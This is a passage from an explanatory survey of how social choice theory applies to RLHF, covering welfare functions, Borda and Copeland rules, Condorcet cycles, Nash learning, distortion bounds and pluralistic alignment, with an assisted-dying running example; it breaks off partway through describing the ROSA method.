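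Rules near the minimum are also easier for one person to manipulate. In an example from Park and colleagues, people report their preferences between two answers as probabilities. The rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one person honestly gives the first answer 60% and everyone else gives it 20%, the combined figure is 33%. If that person exaggerates to 87%, the combined figure rises to about 60%, no matter how many other people there are. With 100 people and a geometric mean, the same exaggeration would raise it only from 20.3% to 20.5%. Park and colleagues propose charging people for the effect of their reports on others, which makes honesty the best strategy, but they acknowledge that most RLHF frameworks don't impose such charges.

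### Experiments that change only the rule

To isolate the effect of a welfare function, researchers need to apply several to the same reward models. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) did this with British political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. Participants in groups of four or five each wrote an opinion. A 70-billion-parameter language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate consensus statements. A reward model used each participant's opinion to predict how far they would agree with each candidate. A power mean of these predictions determined which candidate people saw.

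In one test, the researchers selected statements by the average, the product and the minimum of the predictions, and participants rated the results. Each rule was expected to do best by its own measure, but none did. Only one difference was too large for chance to explain easily. Statements selected by the average had a higher minimum rating than those selected by the minimum, the opposite of what was expected.

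The reward model's predictions were of some use. On questions that divided a group, the statement with the highest predicted average won at least mild agreement from every member 40.8% of the time, compared with 31.9% for the same language model without the selection step. Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the average already helped the least satisfied member, which left little room for the rules to produce different results.

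One of their examples shows how this can happen. The question was whether to ban smoking in the home. The system with selection proposed banning it in public places but not in private homes, while the model without selection proposed a ban in homes with children. All four participants rated the first statement higher, so any rule that satisfies monotonicity would choose it over the second. The 16 candidates may also have been too alike for the rule to matter, because the prompt asked the model for a consensus view. The minimum also depends on a single prediction, so one badly underestimated rating can rule out a good statement.

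In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) went further and trained a policy with each rule. They used a small Gemma model and international survey questions, with a separate reward model for each country. A central server combined the countries' rewards for each response without seeing their data, and the researchers trained the policy on the combined reward with PPO. Besides the average, minimum and maximum, they tried an adaptive rule that gives more influence to countries with poor past scores. Its formula looks like Park and colleagues', but the exponents are positive and small, so the rule behaves much like a weighted average with changing weights.

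In one task, the policy ranked the possible answers to a question. The table shows the results when the reward gave credit for each answer in the right position, with more credit for the top positions.

| Rule used in training | Average score across countries | Worst-served country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

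The minimum produced the lowest score for the worst-served country, but all four scores are within 0.03 of one another, so the order may be chance. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, but that is its average score. In another task, the policy estimated the share of people who would give each answer. When the reward was the similarity between the policy's estimates and a country's predicted shares, all four rules produced the same average error and the same worst-country error, to two decimal places.

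Srewa and colleagues note that opinions in this survey may be relatively easy to reconcile. In their later paper, *APPA*, the minimum did help the worst-off group on the ranking task, though only modestly.

*GTAlign* (2025) found a clearer advantage for a product. It trained policies on two rewards, one for the user's welfare and one for the language model's, and combined them linearly or as a product. The product achieved the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks. But these rewards are more like criteria than groups of people, and a single response can do well on both. Park and colleagues tried five values of α with reward heads for the accuracy, coverage and coherence of summaries, but they published only sample outputs.

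*GT-HarmBench* (2026) compared three rules for choosing the best outcome in a set of two-player game scenarios. The rules maximized the sum of the players' payoffs, the minimum payoff, or the product of each player's gain over their lowest payoff. All three identified the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios. The exceptions were all versions of Chicken, where mutual cooperation often has the same sum as an outcome in which one player gives way. This suggests that the choice of rule should matter when one side's gain offsets the other's loss, as it does with A and B in the assisted-dying example. Experiments whose candidates are mostly compromises provide little evidence about such cases.

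### What one comparison per person can reveal

A fair rule requires information about how rewards vary between people, which typical preference data may not contain. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The average is 2 for both, but the product for one person from each half is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. Half the population prefers each response, so the comparisons split evenly. They would also split evenly if everyone valued both responses at 2 and chose at random, but then the products would be equal. One comparison per person cannot distinguish these two populations, so it cannot show whether the first response has the higher product.

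*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. In its model, a person's utility for a response is a sum of the response's features, weighted by that person's tastes. One comparison from each person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to learn the variance of utility, which a developer would need to penalize inequality.

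For example, suppose half the residents of one town like short answers, half like long ones equally strongly, and nobody cares about formality. In a second town, residents divide in the same way over formality, and nobody cares about length. Every resident has a counterpart with exactly the opposite tastes, so any single comparison splits either town evenly. The two datasets therefore look identical, even though a developer who wants to avoid dividing people should avoid extremes of length in the first town and extremes of formality in the second.

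The developer can tell the two towns apart by giving each person two comparisons. The first is between a short, slightly formal answer and a long, slightly informal one. The second is between a short, slightly informal answer and a long, slightly formal one. People in the first town choose the short answer both times or the long answer both times. People in the second town choose by formality, so they pick one short answer and one long one. Each comparison still splits 50–50, so the developer needs to know which choices came from the same person.

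Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person can identify not only the variance but the entire distribution of tastes. A developer could then apply any welfare function, and the paper shows how to approximate the Nash product. A single graded comparison, which also records whether the preference is strong, works too. These results require several conditions:

- Utilities are linear in known features.
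- The developer can construct comparisons that test every possible combination of features.
- Everyone's taste weights have the same overall length, so nobody cares more in total than anyone else.

The last condition is a strong one for a theory of fairness, because some people care more than others. It also helps explain why one comparison can identify the average in this model, although Shirali and colleagues showed that anonymous comparisons cannot do so in general. The number of people required grows only polynomially with the number of features, but it could still be large because language models represent text with thousands of features.

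The necessary data may already exist. Annotators often judge many pairs, but Ge and colleagues note that developers typically don't record who made each choice. Developers could keep that information with little effort by storing an anonymous ID for each annotator. Group labels solve only part of the problem, because a head fitted to one comparison from each member of group 1 can still hide a division within the group.

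Changing the question people are asked can also reveal more about their preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite a result that asking people to choose the best of three responses can reveal nearly everything about a population's preferences, again under structural conditions. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from indifference that a forced choice hides. Letting people answer "no preference" would reveal at least some of that indifference.

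### Choosing whom to ask

Welfare functions can also guide data collection. *Who Should We Listen to More?* considers a developer who can afford human labels for only 20% of comparisons and must use a language model's guesses for the rest. The guesses are less accurate for some people than for others. The paper gives each person i a utility U_i, equal to 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent that person, and chooses comparisons to maximize

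Σ w_i (U_i + ε)^ρ / ρ,

with a logarithm in place of the power at ρ = 0. The parameter ρ plays the same role as p in the power means. At ρ = 1, only the weighted average matters, and lower values give priority to people whose labels are worst. The weights w_i can favor a group that matters especially for the application.

At each step, the algorithm estimates where the guesses are likely to be wrong and selects the comparison that would add most to the total. The researchers used ε = 0.5 and, in one of their two main settings, ρ = −5. If one person's utility is 0.9 and another's is 0.6, a small improvement in the second person's labels counts about four times as much as the same improvement in the first person's.

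The experiments used simulated people, with labels already in the datasets in place of human answers. Doubling the weights of a designated tenth of the population raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 percentage points at ρ = 1, but lowered the average and the utility of the worst-represented tenth. Lowering ρ from 1 to −5 had a much smaller effect, raising the worst-represented tenth's utility by less than 0.3 points with equal weights.

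The researchers then trained policies with DPO on the mixture of purchased labels and guesses. With ρ = −5 and double weight for the designated group, buying 20% of the labels achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from a complete set of true labels. The welfare settings hardly mattered at this stage. In the two datasets where the researchers compared four settings, each measure of how well the policy predicted the preferences of people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points across them. The method beat both random selection and selecting the comparisons where the model was least certain by at least 0.37 points.

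Most of the benefit therefore came from finding bad guesses, not deciding whose to correct first. The policy also receives a description of each person, so, as in Ramesh and colleagues' method, it can give one person a better answer without giving another a worse one. A policy that gives everyone the same answer would still face a trade-off between people, however well the developer chose the labels.

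## Voting rules and lotteries

Welfare functions depend on how strongly each group prefers one response to another, which is hard to infer from comparisons. Voting rules need only rankings. Developers who fit one pooled reward model to everybody's comparisons are using a voting rule, even if they did not intend to.

### Pooled training is a Borda count

The rule is the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In an election with n candidates, each voter gives n − 1 points to their first choice, n − 2 to their second and so on, and the candidate with the most points wins. In terms of comparisons, a response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random other response z:

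Borda(y) = average over z of P(y preferred to z).

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses in exactly this order, provided that it is free to give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, so

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y).

Both averages count a comparison of y with itself as a tie. The left side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

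In the assisted-dying example, group 1 ranks the responses A, C, B and group 2 ranks them B, C, A. If everyone always chooses the response they prefer, A wins 60% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 40%. The pooled reward model then scores A at 0.27, C at 0 and B at −0.27. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, training on these scores produces A in 93% of replies, compared with 74% for the blend of the two heads. If people choose less consistently, following the Bradley–Terry model with the rewards in the original table, the pooled model leads to 72% A, 11% B and 17% C, almost the same as the blend. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences in reward, so vote shares roughly track average rewards when raters are noisy.

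Many developers reduce split votes to the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote. In this example, A beats two others, C beats one and B beats none.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda score is the average of its percentiles in different people's rankings. A strong preference between two responses therefore counts for more than a weak one only if the person ranks other responses between them. In their college-admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant has the higher average utility but the lower Borda score. They don't think average utility is always the better measure, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

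Like Shirali and colleagues, they prove that no fitting method can always recover the average from anonymous comparisons. In the earlier example where a minority cared twice as much, people chose A 54% of the time although B had the higher average reward. The votes would be the same if everybody preferred A by 0.14.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling when the disagreement is between criteria. They trained one reward model on comparisons that raters had made for helpfulness, one on comparisons made for harmlessness, and one on both sets pooled. They then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the pooled model in 25.1%. A pooled model that predicted a distribution of scores, and ranked responses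 by a very low percentile of it, preferred the harmful response in 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary pooled model. The experiment didn't include an average of the separate helpfulness and harmlessness models, so it doesn't show whether averaging would have avoided the problem.

### Copies of an answer can change the winner

A Borda score depends on which other responses are in the comparison set. Suppose the developer adds two paraphrases of B that everyone recognizes as slightly worse. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B's score rises to 70% because B beats both paraphrases every time.

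| Responses compared | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60% | 40% | 50% | A |
| With two worse copies of A | 80% | 40% | 45% | A |
| With two worse copies of B | 60% | 70% | 55% | B |
| With two worse copies of C | 60% | 40% | 75% | C |

Each person's opinion of A, B and C is the same in every row. The average rewards of the three responses don't change either, so a blend of accurate heads would rank them in the same order every time.

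The reversal in the table depends on raters consistently preferring the original. If they can't tell the copies apart and choose between them at random, A stays ahead. In other cases, even indistinguishable copies can change the winner, because they change how often each response faces each kind of opponent. Halpern and colleagues argue that language models make this problem especially likely, since they tend to produce many versions of the same few answers.

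The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. With the two copies of B in the set, group 1 could put A back in first place by claiming to like B less than its copies. B's score would fall from 70% to 40%, and no other response would score above A's 60%.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others. If the three versions of B share the weight of one response, A's score is 0.57 and B's is 0.54, so A wins again. The developer still has to decide which responses count as similar. Two arguments against assisted dying, one religious and one about pressure on patients, might be near-duplicates by one measure and quite different by another.

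### When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference

If every rater prefers one response to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred response higher. A real reward model may not, because its scores for different responses can't be set independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that this failure can occur when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and the model is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or any of a broad family of other losses.

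A small example shows how. Suppose a reward model sees only the length and accuracy of four answers:

| Answer | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short, less accurate | 0 | 0 |
| Short, more accurate | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 0 |
| Long | 3 | 10 |

Suppose 80% of raters choose the longer of two answers and 20% choose the shorter, but all of them choose the more accurate answer when the lengths are equal. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives each unit of length a weight of 0.79 and each unit of accuracy a weight of −0.058. Of two equally short answers, the less accurate one therefore scores higher, even though every rater prefers the more accurate one.

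The negative weight on accuracy comes from the other comparisons. The long and medium answers each beat a short one 80% of the time. Length alone would predict a much higher win rate for the long answer, so the fit lowers its score by penalizing accuracy. The two short answers differ so little in accuracy that their unanimous comparison hardly affects the result.

In practice, developers usually train the features too, but Halpern and colleagues cite later work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the result to more flexible reward models. Raters are rarely unanimous, but a system that can override unanimous agreement may also treat weaker agreement badly.

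Ge and colleagues also found that linear Bradley–Terry models violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the learned ranking to match the majority's preference on every pair whenever some available reward function does. Micha (2025), in a summary also titled *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, describes a variant of the Copeland rule that satisfies both properties. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a more practical algorithm that sometimes violates them, but less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, credit Hollender and Kraiczy with showing that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss can also enforce both.

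### Letting the heads vote

A developer with separate reward heads can choose the voting rule openly. Each head ranks a set of candidate responses, and the rule combines the rankings.

With only two groups, however, majority voting follows the larger one. Group 1 has 60% of the weight, so it wins every comparison on which the groups disagree, and the combined ranking is always the same as group 1's.

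The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that ranking methods face a general problem. With at least three options and two voters, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- Independence: the group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
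- No dictator: no single voter's ranking always determines the group's.

The Borda count violates independence because adding copies of B reversed the order of A and B, although nobody's preference between the two had changed. Majority voting with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 makes group 1 a dictator.

Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone, so it doesn't show that every method of combining reward heads is unreasonable. If the heads' scores share a unit, a weighted average can satisfy all three conditions, because the order of A and B depends only on their own scores. The theorem therefore makes it more important to find out whether a point means the same to each group.

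Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that democratic input is untenable. They argue that the conditions a voting rule should meet depend on the decision. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and each voter is usually assumed to rank them all. In RLHF, each rater sees only a few of the endless possible responses, and the reward model has to score responses that no rater saw. The developer must therefore decide both how to combine people's preferences and how to generalize them. Dai and Fleisig write that researchers have focused almost entirely on generalization.

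The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, is a working system that uses the predictions of personalized reward models as votes. It helps small groups find common ground on political questions. Like Bakker and colleagues' system, it drafts statements from the participants' written opinions and predicts each participant's view of them. But it combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule, the Schulze method, instead of a welfare function. If one draft beats every other by majority, this method selects it. Otherwise, it compares drafts through chains of majority wins. Participants then criticize the winning draft, and the system writes and selects a revised version in the same way. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

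The system uses the vote to choose a text for one group, so it doesn't have to train a policy that serves everyone. The drafts are also attempts at consensus from the start. Majority voting among A, B and C would select A, but majority voting is less risky for a group whose candidates all resemble C.

### Majorities that go in circles

Three groups can create a problem that two cannot. Suppose the population divides over assisted dying as follows.

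| Group | Share | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | A | C | B |
| 2 | 35% | B | A | C |
| 3 | 25% | C | B | A |

Group 2 opposes legalization but dislikes an evasive answer even more than one it disagrees with. Group 3 prefers a balanced answer, then a cautious one. Each ranking makes sense by itself, but 75% of people prefer A to C, 65% prefer C to B, and 60% prefer B to A, so for every response, a majority prefers some other response. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it leaves no Condorcet winner, which is a response that beats every other in a majority vote.

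No reward function can fit these votes exactly. A would have to score 1.10 above C, C 0.62 above B, and B 0.41 above A, which would put A about 2.12 above itself. The Borda count ranks A first, with a score of 57.5%, even though 60% of people prefer B to A.

Dong and colleagues show that such cycles limit how much a reward model gains from a more detailed representation of the text. More detail lets the reward model distinguish responses that are identical in a crude representation, but it also exposes cycles that no single score can fit. On synthetic data and three real datasets, a representation of intermediate size often fit best.

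A maximal lottery is a probability mix of responses rather than a single winner. On average, it wins at least half of its comparisons against any other response or mix. For the three groups above, it gives A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%. Against a policy that always gives A, it wins 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 50% of comparisons, and it also wins 50% against a policy that always gives B or one that always gives C.

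These probabilities differ from the groups' shares. B is the first choice of 35% of people but appears in half of the replies, because it loses only to C, and C's loss to A limits how often the lottery picks C. The lottery balances wins and losses and doesn't aim for proportional representation.

### Training against an opponent

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turn the same idea into a training method. Instead of a reward model, they fit a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. The ideal policy solves

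max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′),

where P is the average probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. This is a game between two policies, and at its Nash equilibrium neither can do better by changing. For a single prompt without a penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery.

In practice, the current policy writes one response and an opponent writes another. The policy's reward is the probability that people prefer its response. One version of the algorithm uses a geometric mean of the current and initial policies as the opponent, and another uses a moving average of past policies. A KL penalty on both players makes the equilibrium unique.

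The pairwise model can represent cycles, and its predictions for A against B don't depend on how often other responses appeared in the data. When the two worse copies of B are added to the original example, A still beats each other response 60% of the time, so the maximal lottery still picks A. Maximal lotteries ignore exact duplicates, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can change the result no matter how close they are to the original.

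Munos and colleagues argue that Nash learning can also represent diverse preferences better. In their example, majority preferences across three nearly equal groups form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives each of three responses about a third of the time. These proportions change smoothly as the group sizes change. Maximizing a reward instead gives a single response every time, and a tiny change in group sizes can change which one. This is a good argument when majorities form a cycle, but it doesn't carry over to cases with a Condorcet winner.

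### How much average reward a method can lose

Since comparisons don't reveal average rewards, a developer may want to know how much a method can lose by relying on them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, a concept from voting theory:

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy,

in the worst case over all populations. A value of 1 means that nothing is lost, and 2 means that the policy may deliver only half of what was possible.

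In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

P(person prefers y to y′) = σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))).

The number η measures how consistently people choose. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

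D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

The proof uses a population whose votes don't reveal the best response. For example, suppose that η = 5, and that 9% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 91% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.04. The special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but the votes in every comparison split almost evenly. This is because a utility gap of 1 is 25 times as large as a gap of 0.04, but it moves a person's chance of choosing the response they prefer only about ten times as far from 50%.

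Nash learning achieves the bound exactly, so no method can have a better worst case. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of standard RLHF is greater than D and at most D². When people choose very consistently, Nash learning's distortion is about η/2, while RLHF's is at least about η.

| Consistency η | Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

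The choice of method makes little difference at η = 1, where people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 only 73% of the time. The same effect made the pooled model and the blend almost equal in the running example.

The gap can be much larger if the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, measured against the best policy within the same distance of the reference, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. Suppose that nearly everybody values responses a, b and c at 0.1, 0 and 1, but one person in 5,000 values only b. At η = 10, that minority makes b win slightly more often against c than a does. If almost every comparison in the data involves c, the reward model scores b above a. This does no harm if the policy can produce c, but if the reference policy almost never does, training mostly shifts probability between a and b. It then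 favors b, whose average utility is one five-hundredth of a's.

This extreme case depends on a large mismatch between the responses that people compared and those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. If the developer chooses the two responses in each pair in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed η. They point out that the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, compares new and highly ranked models more often than others. Its top model could therefore be much less useful on average than one ranked lower.

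### A minority of 40% that gets nothing

A low distortion guarantees a good average reward, but some groups may still get very little. In the original assisted-dying example, A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so the maximal lottery gives A every time. Group 1's average reward is then 1 and group 2's is 0. The distortion is 1 because A has the highest average reward, 0.6.

A KL penalty spreads out the replies, but as with the blend, the variety comes from the reference policy. Nash learning gives 58% A, 17% B and 25% C when the reference policy is uniform, both players' penalties have a coefficient of 0.1, and people always choose their preferred response. Reducing the coefficient to 0.01 brings A back to over 99%.

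Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that under both methods a slim majority gets its preferred answer every time. If support for one of two answers rises from slightly below 50% to slightly above, the policy goes from never giving that answer to always giving it. They would prefer each answer to appear roughly as often as people rank it first. Picking a random person and giving their favorite answer would achieve this, but the number of people who favor each answer can't be calculated from pairwise vote shares.

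Their method instead works out the largest share of people who could rank each response first. This can't exceed the response's worst result in any comparison, which they call u:

u(y) = min over z of P(y preferred to z), and π(y) = u(y) / Σ u.

In the assisted-dying example, u is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for both B and C. Dividing by the total of 1.4 gives 43% A, 29% B and 29% C. Group 2's average reward rises from 0 to 0.41, while group 1's falls from 1 to 0.56.

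The method gives C 29% of replies, although it is nobody's favorite, because the votes are also consistent with a different population in which 40% of people rank C first and nobody ranks B first. In that population, 40% rank the responses A, B, C, 20% rank them A, C, B and 40% rank them C, B, A, which produces the same three majorities. The policy gives every response at least 1/1.4, or 71%, of the share it deserves under either population.

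In the three-group cycle, the values of u are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Because these add up to 1, the policy matches the first-choice shares exactly, whereas the maximal lottery gives 30%, 50% and 20%. The guarantee can be much weaker when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise vote shares can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its deserved share for all populations, where M is the number of responses.

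Copies can affect this rule too. Slightly worse paraphrases of B do no harm, because they lose every comparison with B and get zero probability. But if people are evenly divided between B and two equally good paraphrases, each version gets the same value of u. The three versions would together make up 55% of the replies, up from 29% for B alone.

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. In the running example, a method that always chooses a Condorcet winner must give A with certainty, so B gets zero probability even though 40% prefer it. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportional shares to the response with the largest u, which is the Condorcet winner if one exists.

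An experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies tested the trade-off between win rate and proportional representation. Standard RLHF and Nash learning won about 78% and 77% of comparisons with a random choice, but some movies that people ranked first never appeared. The proportional policy won 60% of these comparisons, and every movie appeared at least 49% as often as people ranked it first. It also left groups much less to gain from misreporting their preferences.

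The results with a 3-billion-parameter language model were weaker. On questions about favorite colors, the worst-represented color got only about 9% of its proportional share, compared with zero under DPO. In a test where groups wanted different writing styles, the worst-represented group got 50% of its proportional share, up from 38% under DPO, and the win rate against the original model barely fell, from 84.8% to 84.0%. In a similar test with different levels of expertise, the worst-represented group's percentage rose only from 13% to 14%. In the last two tests, another language model classified each response by the group it served, which made the measurements noisy.

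### Guarantees for each group

A system with information about its users can give different people different lotteries. Brodkey and colleagues extend Nash learning in this way. Their algorithm keeps a separate lottery for each group and combines the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to. During training, each comparison updates every group that includes the person who made it. Their method also measures performance for each group against that group's best fixed mix. With enough data, the learned policy has a distortion of at most about D within each group. If almost everyone in a group shares a favorite response, the group's distortion approaches 1.

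In the assisted-dying example, such a policy would give A to group 1 and B to group 2. Everyone would receive a reward of 1, while the best single lottery gives an average reward of 0.6.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups: the whole sample and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Under the new method, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning left some groups worse off than a random choice would, even though it improved the population's average. On ratings of six answers to a science question, generated by a language model, the figures were 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for a random choice.

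The method requires data on each user's group memberships in deployment as well as in training. If those memberships don't predict what people want, the worst-case guarantee is no better than Nash learning's. The method also doesn't help when everyone reads the same text, because everyone then has to receive one group's favorite.

Serving each group its favorite answer may be harmless for coffee, but on assisted dying, supporters of legalization would read only the case for it and opponents only the case against. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. A user's rating of a single answer wouldn't reflect that harm, so neither the reward heads nor the distortion calculated from them would include it.

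## Policies that keep several answers

Serving each group its favorite answer requires data on who is asking, and it is only one way to keep disagreement in a policy. Researchers use the name pluralistic alignment for the effort to make AI systems serve people with different values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims for it:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, in one response or in a set. (Political scientists use "Overton window" for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.)
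- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as people in some population would.

In the assisted-dying example, a model that always gives C serves the Overton aim. A steerable model gives A or B on request, and a distributional model gives A in 60% of replies and B in 40%.

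A model can meet one aim and fail another. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates is badly wrong about both, but its answers still match the overall 50–50 split. They also sorted 29 papers by aim and by whose views defined success, and found that only four pursued the Overton aim.

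A policy trained on one number per response can meet the Overton aim, because a single response can cover several views. The reward only has to rank C first, which the blend would do if each group valued C above 0.6. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary alignment already fits this aim, since long chatbot answers usually mention a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model that learned through RLHF to present several views. Sorensen and colleagues are less sure that ordinary training achieves this aim, because people tend to prefer assertive answers.

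A single averaged reward can also be enough to train a steerable model if the prompt states the perspective. When a user asks for the case for legalization, both groups may agree that response A follows the request and response B doesn't, so A has the highest average reward. B has the highest when the user asks for the case against it. This works only if raters judge how well a response follows the request, whether or not they agree with its conclusion.

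The distributional aim is much harder to meet. Without a penalty, a 60/40 split never earns a higher expected reward under a single reward model than giving A every time. With a KL penalty, the shares depend on β and the reference policy as well as on people's views.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the KL penalty can make a policy practically ignore a minority's preferences, even when the reward model is perfect. They call this extreme case "preference collapse".

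Suppose a share p of people prefer one of two answers, and the reward gap is exactly log(p/(1 − p)), as the Bradley–Terry model requires. Training then multiplies the reference policy's odds by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With a uniform reference policy, the majority's answer appears in these shares of replies:

| Support for the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
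| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The trained policy reproduces the population's split only if the KL penalty coefficient β is 1, and Meta used 0.01 or 0.005 for Llama 2. Even β = 1 fails if the reference policy favors one answer. For example, if the reference policy gives the majority's answer 10% of the time, training with β = 1 on a 51–49 preference raises that share only to 10.4%.

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The optimal policy is then π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), which matches the population's split between two answers whatever the reference policy was. An entropy bonus alone would also favor gibberish, so in practice they apply it only to responses that resemble natural language. Compared with standard RLHF, their method lowered the KL divergence between the trained policy and the distribution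 implied by the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

So one number per response can meet the distributional aim when there are two answers, but it fails with the three in the running example. If people always choose the response they prefer, the pooled reward model scores A at 0.27, C at 0 and B at −0.27, and the formula turns these scores into 43% A, 33% C and 25% B. C gets a third of the replies although it is nobody's favorite, because pairwise votes don't show how many people rank a response first.

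Sorensen and colleagues measured the narrowing in real models, all from 2024 or earlier. They compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, before and after alignment training, with people's answers. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For scale, the distance between Japanese and American survey respondents was 0.26.

| Model | Distance from Americans' opinions, before | After | Distance from people's personality-test answers, before | After |
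|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

GPT-3's answers moved closer to people's on the personality test, but the researchers could not confirm how OpenAI had trained the two versions they compared. The aligned models also concentrated their probability on fewer answers.

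Preference training isn't the only cause, since Alpaca and Tulu, two descendants of the original LLaMA that learned by imitating example answers, also moved farther from people's answers on every comparison. A multiple-choice test also can't show whether a longer answer would have mentioned other views. A model's answers may become more alike even as each one covers more views.

More recent evidence suggests that small groups fare worse than the average shows. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with ordinary DPO and measured how strongly it favored the responses people preferred over those they rejected. On two datasets, this margin tended to be smaller for education groups with few annotators. The difference was hidden in the overall average because every comparison counted equally and these groups had supplied few of them.

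### Rewarding the best of several responses

In June 2026, GX-Chen and colleagues released a training method that can make a spread of answers optimal without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. They call it ROSA, short for Randomized Objectives, Set Actions. In its main version, training proceeds as follows for each prompt:

1. The policy writes n responses independently.
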